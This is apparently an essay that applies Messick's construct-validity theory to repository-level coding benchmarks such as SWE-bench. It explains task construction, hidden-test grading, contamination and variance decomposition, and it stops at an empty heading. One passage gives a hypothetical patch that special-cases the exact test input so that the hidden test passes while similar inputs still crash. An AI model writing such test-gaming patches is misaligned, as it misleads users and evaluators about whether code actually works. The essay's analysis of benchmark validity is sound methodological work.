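# Do high scores on repository-level coding benchmarks measure software engineering ability? Messick's test for construct-irrelevant variance applied to coding agents

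## What repository-level coding benchmarks are and what their scores are said to show

A repository-level coding benchmark is a standardised test for AI systems that write software. In each task, the system receives a real codebase, often with thousands of files, and a written request for a change, such as a bug report. The system edits the code, and the edit counts as a success if it passes automated tests that the system has not seen. The system's score is the share of tasks it completes successfully.

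The best known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now report scores from its successors and competing benchmarks when they release new models, usually under the heading "coding", and many readers take the scores as a measure of software engineering ability. Knowing how the tasks are created and automatically graded helps in judging whether the scores support that interpretation.

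### Repositories, issues and tests

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder of files stored with the history of every change to them. Each saved point in that history is a commit, and programmers can return the code to any earlier commit. Many open-source projects keep their repositories on GitHub, a website where users report bugs or request features by opening an issue, a short public post. A contributor can respond by writing a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, and proposing it in a pull request. The project's maintainers review the pull request, often after some discussion, and merge the patch if they accept it.

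A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of the code and compares the result with what the programmer expected. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The pull request that fixed the crash also added a line to the project's tests to check that `kernS` turns this text into the right algebraic expression. This check fails on the old code and passes on the new code. Large projects have thousands of such checks and rerun them after each change to make sure it has not broken other code.

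### One task from start to finish

To build the *SWE-bench* benchmark, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) downloaded about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. One of them was pull request 8713 in Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from code. It addressed an issue where a Sphinx extension formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a certain setting was on.

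A pull request became a candidate if it had been merged, resolved an issue (the researchers searched for phrases such as "fixes #24"), and changed at least one test file. These criteria left 11,407 candidates. A script then split each one into a test patch, which contained the changes to test files, and a gold patch, which contained all other changes and served as the human-written reference solution.

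The researchers rolled each codebase back to its base commit, the state just before the pull request, and ran the tests twice, once with only the test patch added and once with the gold patch added as well. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, so they represent the problem in the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that existing behaviour still works. Jimenez and colleagues threw out candidates that had no fail-to-pass test or would not install. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call functions that only the gold patch introduces, because even a human developer would be unlikely to guess those functions' names. This left 2,294 tasks, 187 of them from Sphinx.

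The AI system being tested receives the rolled-back codebase and the text of the issue, but not the gold patch or the tests, which are therefore called hidden tests.

A language model ("model" for short) takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open files or run commands on its own. So in 2023, Jimenez and colleagues selected files for the model, pasted them into its input with the issue, and had it write a patch in one go. For the Sphinx task, that input included 1,558 lines of context. Today the system being tested is usually an agent, which is a model combined with a scaffold, the software around the model that supplies tools, prompts, memory and the action loop. The model requests an action, such as searching the code for a word, the scaffold carries it out and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until the model submits its change or runs out of budget. The tools in SWE-agent,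 a common scaffold, include a file viewer that shows 100 lines at a time and an editor that automatically checks the code for mistakes (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*).

Another layer of software, the evaluation harness, sets up the tasks, launches the agents and runs the tests. The research group Epoch AI runs each task in a container, an isolated environment on a computer. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the issue, because that history includes the human solution.

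To grade a submission, the harness takes a clean copy of the rolled-back codebase, installs it, applies the test patch and then the agent's patch, and runs the tests. The agent passes the task only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the log counts as a failure, and so does a patch that does not fit the code even after an automatic repair. There is no partial credit. SWE-bench tasks have nine fail-to-pass tests on average, with a median of 51 further tests for existing behaviour, and one failure among them sinks the attempt. The score for the whole benchmark is the pass rate:

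pass rate = (tasks on which all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass) ÷ (all tasks)

On the Sphinx task, a model that the researchers had trained for this kind of work rewrote the right function, but as if the setting were always on. The gold patch checks the setting first. The model's version failed a test that compares the documentation Sphinx produces with the setting off, so the model scored zero on the task. The tests correctly rejected a change that was meant to address the user's complaint but was wrong for everyone else.

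### From SWE-bench to the benchmarks of late 2026

The best model in the original comparison, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks when an ordinary search method chose which files it saw. Agents quickly raised scores, and by August 2024 the top entry on the SWE-bench leaderboard scored 20%.

OpenAI suspected that flawed tasks caused some of the remaining failures. Working with the SWE-bench team, it had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious flaw, and released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, resolved 33.2% of these tasks with the best scaffold, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Verified scores soon became the standard figure in model announcements.

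In September 2025 the data company Scale AI followed with a harder benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Scale AI published 731 of these, kept 858 back for later checks, and took 276 from the private code of startups. As in SWE-bench, each task has a base commit, a gold patch and two sets of tests. The main change to the task is that people rewrite the issue and add a list of requirements, so that the agent has enough information to satisfy the tests. Scores were much lower than on Verified, where most top models scored over 70% at the time. Scale Labs reported 23.3% for GPT-5 on the public tasks.

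OpenAI, the most prominent supporter of both benchmarks, then withdrew its support for each. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced on 23 February 2026 that the company had stopped reporting Verified scores, citing tests that reject correct solutions and models that had seen the solutions in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scores on Pro were already climbing fast, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, less than five months after the endorsement.

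No single successor has taken over. In October 2026, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues reviewed the release documents of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon for *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026) and found nine coding benchmarks. Only two appeared in the documents for all three models: DeepSWE, whose tasks people write from scratch, and Terminal-Bench, which covers command-line work more generally. SWE-bench Pro appeared only in Anthropic's report. Anthropic announced its next model on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The accompanying product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, listed two benchmarks under "agentic coding", FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (69.9%).

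### Three readings of a score

Suppose an agent scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The most modest interpretation is that, on some date, a particular model in a particular scaffold submitted changes for 500 tasks, and 400 of the changes passed every hidden test. If the harness worked properly, this is a record of what happened, but it is of little use because human developers fixed those bugs long ago.

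A more useful reading is "can resolve issues like these", which already requires two inferences. The first is that a patch that passes the tests has resolved the issue. In the SymPy example, a patch that recognised the exact text `(2*x)/(x-1)` and returned the expected answer would pass the new check, but similar inputs would still crash. The second is that results on the sampled tasks extend to tasks outside the sample, which requires a definition of "like these". Brand and Denain provide one for Verified, which they say mainly tests whether a model and its scaffold can find their way around a Python codebase and fix small, well-defined issues. They would treat near-perfect scores as strong evidence of that ability, but they are wary of generalising to software engineering as a whole.

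The broadest reading of a high score is that the system "has software engineering capability". If so, that ability should also show up in work outside the benchmark, such as clarifying what a client wants, designing a system or reviewing someone else's code. Measurement researchers call such an attribute a construct. People cannot observe a construct directly, so they infer it from performance on tasks.

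Benchmark developers and laboratories often write as though scores measure software engineering ability in general. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that solving SWE-bench requires the "skills and knowledge possessed by experienced software engineers", although they cautioned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code. Deng and colleagues presented SWE-bench Pro as a testbed that "more faithfully captures the complexity and diversity of real-world software development". OpenAI's criticisms also assume that scores are supposed to reflect something beyond performance on the benchmark itself. In 2024 it argued that SWE-bench underestimated models' "autonomous software engineering capabilities", and in 2026 that gains on SWE-bench Verified had stopped reflecting "real-world software development abilities".

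Repository-level coding benchmarks rarely come with an explicit statement of what they are meant to measure. Berndt and colleagues could analyse eight benchmarks on this point and found such a statement for only two, DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench covering nine programming languages. They had to infer what the other six were meant to measure. Seven of the eight nonetheless used the same kind of score, a pass rate.

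When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called it "the best model for software engineering to date" and included a table with six rows of coding results. Astra leads in three rows. In the other three, two from versions of FrontierCode and one from a composite index, at least one Claude model scores slightly higher. Each row may accurately record tests passed or points earned, but supporting OpenAI's claim also requires a view of what software engineering consists of and how much each row has to do with it, which the table cannot provide.

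How these scores are interpreted matters for more than marketing. In 2024 OpenAI was using SWE-bench as one of several evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks, to judge how far its models could act on their own. For that purpose, the company needed to know what a model could do in situations nobody had tested, so a record of past tests was not enough.

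The broad reading is also reasonable. The best score was 2% on SWE-bench in 2023 and 80% in 2026 on a successor designed to be harder, which probably reflects some growth in real ability. But we cannot tell from the pass rate alone how much of the rise comes from better engineering and how much from other things, such as familiarity with the particular tasks. Berndt and colleagues describe some of the evidence that would help, including evidence that the tasks and grading criteria cover the intended ability and that scores are stable and predict related outcomes. Educational testers have long faced the same problem with exams for people, and the psychologist Samuel Messick developed a general theory of how to approach it. For coding agents, the question is what evidence would justify inferring software engineering capability from passing these tests.

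## Messick's account of validity and how it detects construct-irrelevant variance

Messick developed his theory of validity at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams. He named the ways an inference from a score to an ability can go wrong, and suggested checking for them by treating each unwanted influence on the score as a rival explanation and testing it.

### Constructs without a criterion

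In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists mostly validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome they already cared about. An entrance exam was valid if the students who did well on it later earned good grades. This method suits an admissions office that wants to predict grades, but it is less useful for tests of anxiety or intelligence, because no single outcome is equivalent to either one.

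Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that the test measures proneness to anxiety. The test might measure academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would sweat too. In the example, the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. A test of ambition should have correlated with career aims, so these results weaken the ambition explanation and support the anxiety one.

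Cronbach and Meehl called the system of laws connecting a construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs a nomological network. The word "anxiety" has scientific meaning only because a theory links it to things people can check. "Software engineering capability" needs a network of the same kind. Someone who attributes this capability to an agent should be able to say what follows from it, for instance that the agent will repair bugs in unfamiliar codebases, or that experienced maintainers will accept its patches.

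Their account also explains how a test can replace the standard people first used to judge it. Early users trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot or cold. The readings then proved far more regular than touch (samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading), so touch stopped being the standard. Similarly, developers' opinions of an agent are a sensible first check on a benchmark, but disagreement with them does not automatically count against the benchmark.

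In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a way of laying out data to check for rival explanations of scores. A researcher measures at least two attributes by at least two methods and correlates every set of results with every other. Suppose researchers measure how well coding agents fix bugs and how well they review code, each by automated tests and by expert ratings. If the automated tests of bug fixing measure that ability, their results should agree with the experts' ratings of it, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent evidence. That correlation should also be higher than the correlation between the automated results for bug fixing and those for code review, which is discriminant evidence. If the two sets of automated results correlate at 0.9 and the two measures of bug fixing at only 0.3, the automated scores mostly reflect how agents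 cope with automated tests.

### Validity as a judgement about an interpretation

By the 1980s testers commonly recognised three types of validity (content, criterion and construct) and accepted evidence of one type in place of the others. In *Validity* (1987), a book-length ETS report, Messick argued that construct validity is the only type and that it requires several lines of evidence. His chapter of the same title in the 1989 edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement* became the standard statement of this view. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) is a shorter version.

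One type of validity evidence cannot stand in for the rest, as a story told in 1984 by the ETS psychologist Norman Frederiksen shows. During the Second World War, his group studied which tests predicted grades at a school for gunner's mates, the sailors who maintain a ship's guns. To his surprise, reading comprehension and other verbal tests predicted grades best. When he visited the school, he found that instructors taught mostly through lectures and demonstrations based on manuals, and that the final exams covered the lectures and manuals. His group introduced exams in which students had to service real guns. Grades fell, students began practising on guns, and instructors removed the classroom chairs to make room for more guns. Scores then rose, and mechanical aptitude and knowledge became the best predictors. The verbal tests had correlated with the original grades, but those grades were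 a bad measure of gun maintenance.

Messick defined validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support people's interpretations of scores and the actions they base on them. By this definition, calling a test valid makes little sense without saying what it is valid for. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". The same SWE-bench Verified score might support the narrow interpretation, about small bugs in Python libraries, quite well but the broad one, about software engineering ability, badly.

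Validity is also "a matter of degree, not all or none" in Messick's *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), and new findings can strengthen or undermine it. Scores depend on the test takers and the setting as well as the questions, so an interpretation can lose support even when the test stays the same. This is roughly what happened to SWE-bench Verified once newer models had seen the solutions in training.

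Messick wrote about people, but he deliberately used the word "score" for almost any summary of consistent performance, including the performance of groups, objects and institutions. His logic for checking an inference from a score therefore applies to software too. It is a separate question whether an agent has the kind of stable trait that psychologists attribute to people. Statistical models for estimating traits, such as item response models, assume that such a trait exists.

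The most disputed part of Messick's theory concerns social consequences. He drew a two-by-two table that crossed interpretation and use with evidence and consequences, put construct validity in every cell, and admitted that the cells overlapped. Shepard (2016) lists the table as a mistake, because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together. Messick thought that harmful consequences count against validity only when they come from a flaw in the measurement, which is a narrower position than critics sometimes assume. If a company rejects a coding agent because of a low score, the harm to the vendor counts against validity if a fault in the evaluation harness made half of the agent's patches fail, but not if the score is low because the agent cannot fix bugs.

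### Six aspects of the evidence

Messick treated construct validity as a single concept with six aspects for testers to consider. He did not require a study of each aspect for every test, but a tester who leaves one out should be able to defend the omission.

| Aspect | Evidence Messick looked for | Question for a coding benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant, representative and technically sound | Do the tasks cover the important parts of software engineering? |
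| Substantive | Test takers actually use the processes that the theory describes | Do agents pass by diagnosing and repairing the fault, or by some other route? |
| Structural | The scoring matches the structure of the construct | Does an all-or-nothing pass rate reflect how engineering skills combine? |
| Generalizability | Scores hold across tasks, settings, occasions and scorers | Would other repositories, scaffolds or repeated runs give similar results? |
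| External | Scores relate to other measures as the theory predicts | Do agents with higher scores do better in real projects? |
| Consequential | The effects of using the scores do not stem from flaws in the measurement | What happens when laboratories make release or safety decisions on these scores? |

Benchmark developers put most of their visible effort into content, for example by taking tasks from real repositories and having programmers review them. Messick thought such expert judgement was necessary but not sufficient, because experts can judge what a task seems to require but not how a particular test taker solved it. He wanted direct evidence of the solution process, such as think-aloud recordings, eye movements, or the time spent on each step.

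The structural aspect is easy to overlook because adding up points seems natural. A total lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. On SWE-bench, an agent that resolves every simple issue and no difficult one can get the same pass rate as an agent with a more even record. A total is a reasonable summary if strengths offset weaknesses in the construct too, but for some purposes an employer or a safety team would need a profile of scores, or a minimum standard in each area.

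### Two threats, and two directions of error

Messick named two main ways scores can misrepresent a construct, and he thought every test suffers from both to some extent. In construct underrepresentation, the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, as a driving test would if it included no driving in traffic. In construct-irrelevant variance, the test is too broad, and the scores also reflect something outside the construct. The gunnery exams had both problems, because they left out guns and rewarded reading.

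Construct-irrelevant variance can raise or lower scores. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge with unnecessarily hard reading. On a chemistry test like this, a student who knows the chemistry but struggles with the English gets a score that understates their knowledge. His example of irrelevant easiness is a sight-reading exam, in which musicians play a piece that is supposed to be new to them. If a candidate has already practised the piece, the examiner overestimates their sight-reading. Clues in the wording or format of a question can also inflate scores.

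Messick warned that construct-irrelevant variance matters especially in "authentic" simulations of real work, because a rich setting contains many clues and some of them have nothing to do with the construct. A real repository is such a setting, with a history, file names and documentation that all help an agent. People have to argue about which kinds of help count as part of software engineering.

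People may well disagree about what counts as irrelevant, since that depends on the construct. Messick's example is a mathematics test in which students must explain their reasoning. Skill in explaining is irrelevant if the construct is mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in the score if the construct is "mathematical power", which American mathematics teachers had defined to include communication. Intended use matters too. Someone who only wants to predict success in a job that requires both chemistry and fluent reading can welcome the reading demands of a chemistry test.

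An issue given to a coding agent may leave out an important detail. If the construct is writing code to a given specification, guessing the detail correctly is irrelevant luck. If the construct includes working from the vague requests that engineers often receive, some skill at inferring what the user wants should count, but guessing the arbitrary name of a function that appears only in the hidden tests still should not. Most coding benchmarks don't explicitly state their construct, so their users have no agreed basis for calling anything irrelevant.

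### What reliability leaves out

A little algebra shows why construct-irrelevant variance is hard to notice. Classical test theory, which psychologists had worked out by about 1950, splits an observed score into a part that would recur if the same person took the test again and a random error that would not. The recurring part contains everything stable about the performance, whether or not it belongs to the construct. Splitting it in two gives:

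X = T + B + E

Here X is the observed score, T the contribution of the construct, B the contribution of a nuisance such as reading skill or familiarity with the tasks, and E random error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation and measures how far scores spread out across test takers. If the random error is unrelated to T and B, then:

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(T, B) + Var(E)

The covariance Cov(T, B) is positive when systems with more of the construct also tend to gain more from the nuisance, negative when they tend to gain less, and zero when the two are uncorrelated.

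Suppose that across a group of coding agents T has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, B of 4 and E of 2, and that the three are uncorrelated. The variances are 36, 16 and 4, which makes 56 in total. Reliability is the share of the variance that would recur on a retest:

reliability = (36 + 16) ÷ 56 = 0.93

share from the construct = 36 ÷ 56 = 0.64

A reliability of 0.93 is high, and someone who reran the benchmark would find nearly the same ranking, but more than a quarter of the variance (16 ÷ 56 = 0.29) comes from the nuisance. Averaging four runs of each agent would cut the error variance from 4 to 1 and raise reliability to 0.98. The construct's share of the variance would rise only to 0.68, because more runs give a more precise estimate of T and B together.

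The shares also depend on which agents are compared. If the weaker agents drop out and the rest are close in ability, the standard deviation of T might fall from 6 points to 2 while B and E stay the same. The total variance would then be 4 + 16 + 4 = 24. Reliability would still be fairly high at 0.83, but the construct would account for only 4 ÷ 24 = 0.17 of the variance. A benchmark can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones quite well but provide very little information about which of the top three is best.

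When T and B are correlated, there is no single correct way to divide up the variance. If the correlation in the original example is 0.5, perhaps because the developers of the most capable models have also trained them on the most code from these repositories, the covariance is 0.5 × 6 × 4 = 12 and the total variance rises to 80. Of this, 45% comes from T alone, 20% from B alone, 30% from their covariance and 5% from error. The scores now track the construct more closely, with a correlation between X and T of 0.89 instead of 0.80, because B mostly favours agents that already have higher T. But they also exaggerate the gaps between agents, since an agent with one more point of T scores 1.33 points higher on average.

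A nuisance can also distort scores without adding any variance. If a leaked hint adds 10 points to every agent's score, then B is the same for all of them and its variance is zero. Agents that deserved 50%, 60% and 70% score 60%, 70% and 80%. The ranking, the gaps and every correlation with other measures stay the same, so a study that looks only at correlations will miss the distortion. But the inflated scores will mislead anyone who relies on their level. If a company adds safeguards once an agent passes 65%, for example, two agents now cross the line instead of one. Comparisons over time will also be distorted if the leak happened between one year's models and the next. If the hint had instead helped only the weakest agent, by 15 points, the ranking would have been wrong, because that agent would have moved from last place to second.

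All of this is idealised, because a pass rate cannot exceed 100% and so nuisances do not simply add up near the top of the scale. The larger difficulty is that nobody observes T and B separately. Cronbach and Meehl showed how correlations can partly separate them. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that scores on a supposed creativity test correlate at 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring 0.40 gives 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The share due to creativity would lie between 36% and 84%. They called the 36% figure tentative, since the test and the laboratory problem might share something irrelevant, and concluded that a single coefficient cannot generally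 express construct validity.

### Testing a rival explanation

Since no statistic separates the construct from the nuisance automatically, a researcher has to go looking for particular nuisances. Messick did not reduce this to a recipe, but his writing and Cronbach and Meehl's suggest a fairly definite procedure. The researcher states the construct, names something else that might be producing the scores, and works out an observation on which the two explanations would differ. The most direct way to get that observation is an experiment that changes the rival cause and leaves the construct alone. If T stays fixed while B changes, the difference between an agent's two scores is:

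X₂ − X₁ = (B₂ − B₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

Averaging over many runs shrinks the error term, and what remains is the effect of the nuisance.

Psychologists have long used this method to test whether scores on a personality questionnaire reflect how applicants want to appear. They give the questionnaire once with instructions to answer truthfully and once with instructions to impress an employer. The respondents' personalities stay the same, so a large shift in scores limits what psychologists can conclude about personality when they use the questionnaire normally.

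Time limits on the SAT, the American college admissions exam, are a less clear-cut case. The mathematics section should measure mathematical reasoning, but scores may also depend on speed. If most students have enough time, giving them more should change their scores little. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman and colleagues at ETS reported the effect of allowing one and a half times the usual time per question. On a scale from 200 to 800, average scores rose by less than 10 points on the verbal section and by about 30 points in mathematics. Students with scores of 400 or below gained nothing. The time limit therefore lowered some students' mathematics scores more than others', so it could affect comparisons between students as well as average scores. Whether the 30 points are a flaw depends on the construct, because a tester who considers fluent calculation part of mathematical skill could regard them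 as relevant.

When an experiment is impractical, researchers can examine how test takers produce their answers. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which many students' errors come from misreading the question. A low score may then reflect poor reading rather than weak mathematics. On a coding benchmark, a researcher reading the agent's log might find that it located the fault and reasoned about the repair, or that it tried changes at random until the visible tests passed.

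Coding agents are in some ways better subjects for this work than people. People remember tests they have taken, so psychologists have to use separate groups or parallel versions. A researcher can run the same version of a model on the same task hundreds of times with no memory carried over between runs, change one thing about the set-up, and record every command. The record contains only the agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down, which may not fully explain what it did.

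Holding the construct fixed is usually the hard part. Suppose a researcher suspects that agents succeed by picking up on particular phrases in the issues. The researcher rewords every issue, keeps the code and the hidden tests, and finds that the pass rate drops by 12 points. The drop would fit the suspicion, but it would also fit a rewrite that left out information a human engineer would have needed, which would make the tasks harder for a reason relevant to the construct. Asking engineers to solve both versions would help distinguish the two explanations, because they should do about equally well if the rewrite preserved the problem.

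Cronbach and Meehl made the same point about failed predictions in general. When the data contradict a prediction, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been badly designed. A successful prediction is also limited evidence, because an agent whose scores don't drop when issues are reworded may still benefit from something nobody has thought to vary. The case for an interpretation gets stronger as plausible rivals fail, especially when they are tested in different ways.

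### Other accounts of validity

Some measurement theorists think Messick made the concept of validity too complicated. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes mercury expand. It was valid before anyone could explain why, so on this view validity is a fact about the test, separate from the evidence for it.

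An instrument can measure one quantity and not another even when the two correlate almost perfectly in some group. If the taller people in a group are always heavier, bathroom scales will rank them by height, but the scales still measure weight. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score instead of collecting correlations with other attributes. Borsboom (2006) complained that psychologists' routine analyses still consisted largely of computing internal consistency, running principal components analyses and looking over tables of correlations, much as in the 1950s.

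The causal definition is harder to apply to a broad, mixed construct. If "software engineering capability" is only a convenient name for many loosely related skills, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores, in which case the first condition fails whatever the benchmark. That would be an important finding, but people would still need to know which narrower conclusions the scores support. The definition also needs an addition to handle contamination by other causes. In the worked example, the construct exists and causes differences in scores, so both conditions, taken literally, hold even though 29% of the variance comes from other sources.

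Michael Kane accepted that validity concerns interpretations and tried to make validation more manageable. *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, his report for the testing organisation ACT, separates an interpretive argument from a validity argument. The interpretive argument lays out the inferences and assumptions that lead from test performance to a conclusion, and the validity argument evaluates them. For a coding benchmark, the chain might run from "the patch passed the hidden tests" to "the patch is correct", then to "the agent can resolve other issues of this kind", and finally to "the agent is a capable software engineer, so the company can rely on it". Each step needs its own support, because the conclusion fails if any step fails.

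Kane's approach shows where evidence is missing, but people can leave a step out of the argument without noticing. For one of his examples, a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, Kane examined seven assumptions. Messick pointed out that none of them dealt with the use of a total score, which lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another. Messick saw his six aspects as a way to catch such gaps, and the two approaches work well together.

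Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen raised a different objection in 2007. They thought that unifying everything under construct validity had left test developers with an enormous and vague task. In their view, developers of an educational test should first consider what it contains, how they built it and how reliable it is. They treated the test's relations with outside variables and the effects of using it as separate matters. This may appeal to benchmark developers, because many problems in published benchmarks are unsolvable tasks or unfair hidden tests, which developers can check for without first settling what software engineering is. But a well-built exam can still reward something its developers did not intend, as the sight-reading exam does when a candidate has practised the piece, and the developers will not discover this by inspecting the exam alone.

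These theorists disagree mainly about what the word "valid" should apply to, and less about what a researcher should do next about a suspicious benchmark score. Borsboom and colleagues would want to know what causes agents to pass, Kane would want support for inferring ability from passing, and Messick would want to rule out rival explanations. All three could learn from the same experiment, in which the researcher changes a suspected cause and reruns the agents.

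### Validity theory in machine learning

Machine learning researchers began using these ideas well before coding agents became common. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that many computer systems that make decisions about people depend on constructs that can't be observed, such as a defendant's risk of committing another crime or a patient's medical need. Developers measure substitutes instead, such as past healthcare costs for medical need. If some patients receive less care than others with the same illness, their costs are lower and the system underestimates their need. Jacobs and Wallach traced a good deal of unfairness to such mismatches between a construct and its measurement, and they adapted tests of reliability and validity from the social sciences to detect them.

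Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues applied validity theory to AI evaluation more broadly in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). They start from the claim someone wants to make and work out what evidence it requires. A high score on a set of mathematics problems may be enough to show that a model can solve problems of that type. The claim that the model has a general ability to reason needs much more evidence, including results from other kinds of task. The claim that a high coding score shows software engineering ability is also broad, and it depends first on how much of software engineering the tasks cover.

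## How much of software engineering the tasks cover

Evaluators have to decide what the construct includes before they can check a benchmark for construct underrepresentation. Messick wanted test developers to study the field, for example through a job analysis, which records what people in an occupation do, and then choose tasks that cover all the important parts. He noted that "important" can refer to what people actually do or to what distinguishes experts from others, and that these usually call for different tasks. A test modelled on an engineer's working week might contain many small bug fixes, while a test of expertise would probably give more space to designing systems and finding problems in other people's plans.

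### What developers say they measure

Berndt and colleagues found an explicitly stated construct for only two of eight benchmarks, and they labelled all eight based on the developers' descriptions. They labelled three "software engineering capability", although the tasks in these three are quite different. DeepSWE has 113 long programming tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 issues to resolve. SWE-Atlas has 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 requests to write tests and 70 requests for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). An agent could be excellent at one of these and poor at another, and the main result for all three benchmarks is a pass rate.

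An agent whose patches pass tests has shown some skill at implementation. Berndt and colleagues point out that this does not necessarily show that it can understand requirements, design an architecture, review code or maintain an existing system. Their analysis identifies possible threats to validity but does not establish that any benchmark is invalid, and they did not systematically check what validation work the benchmark developers had done. A benchmark without a stated construct may still contain well-chosen tasks, but outsiders have no stated construct to judge them against.

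Developers of other language-model benchmarks seem to define their constructs more often. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. In 78.2% of the papers, the developers defined what they wanted to measure. The comparison with two in eight is rough because eight is a small number, the larger review stops at 2024, and some of the newer coding benchmarks come from company blog posts that no conference reviewed.

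A definition alone does not settle much, either. Of the definitions Bean and colleagues found, 47.8% were of concepts that researchers define in conflicting ways or cannot define clearly, such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of all the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers intended, even though the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of real-world tasks.

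The review also found that benchmark developers relied entirely on data that was easy to get in 12.3% of cases, and drew at least some tasks at random from a defined set in 17.1%. Random selection gives the clearest justification for generalising from the tasks in a benchmark to the ones left out. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of convenient data with a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy for students, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

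### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The choice of tasks for SWE-bench also had a practical reason, since every task needed at least one fail-to-pass test. Pure refactoring seldom produces one because the code should behave the same before and after. Code review, design discussions and decisions not to build something produce no merged patch of their own to collect. Brand and Denain argue that these filters strongly favour small, isolated bugs. For SWE-bench Verified, reviewers also removed tasks with unclear descriptions, including some that an engineer could have solved with more context.

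The resulting mix of tasks is narrow. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the 500 tasks in Verified are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, classified the tasks by hand and got almost the same result, with 441 bug reports, 41 feature requests and 18 refactorings.

Most of the tasks are also short. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need less than 15 minutes to fix 39% of them, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. The gold patches change an average of 5 lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the group rated at one to four hours.

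The time estimates may be too low. The research organisation METR had engineers fix four of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the overall figures, and Brand and Denain could not tell how well those engineers knew the code. The number of changed lines does support the order of the time groups.

Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and the five largest of the twelve repositories supply over 80%. Skill with Django therefore raises an agent's score much more than skill with any of the smaller projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

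This matters because a pass rate is a weighted average, and the task mix sets the weights. Dividing Verified into tasks rated at under an hour (91%) and longer tasks (9%) gives:

pass rate = 0.91 × (pass rate on short tasks) + 0.09 × (pass rate on long tasks)

Suppose an agent passes 95% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, for an overall score of 88%. If a new version passes 60% of the long tasks and does no better on the short ones, its overall score rises only to 92%, even though its pass rate on long tasks has tripled. Someone who wants to know about longer projects would learn more from separate pass rates for short and long tasks.

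### Different changes under the same label

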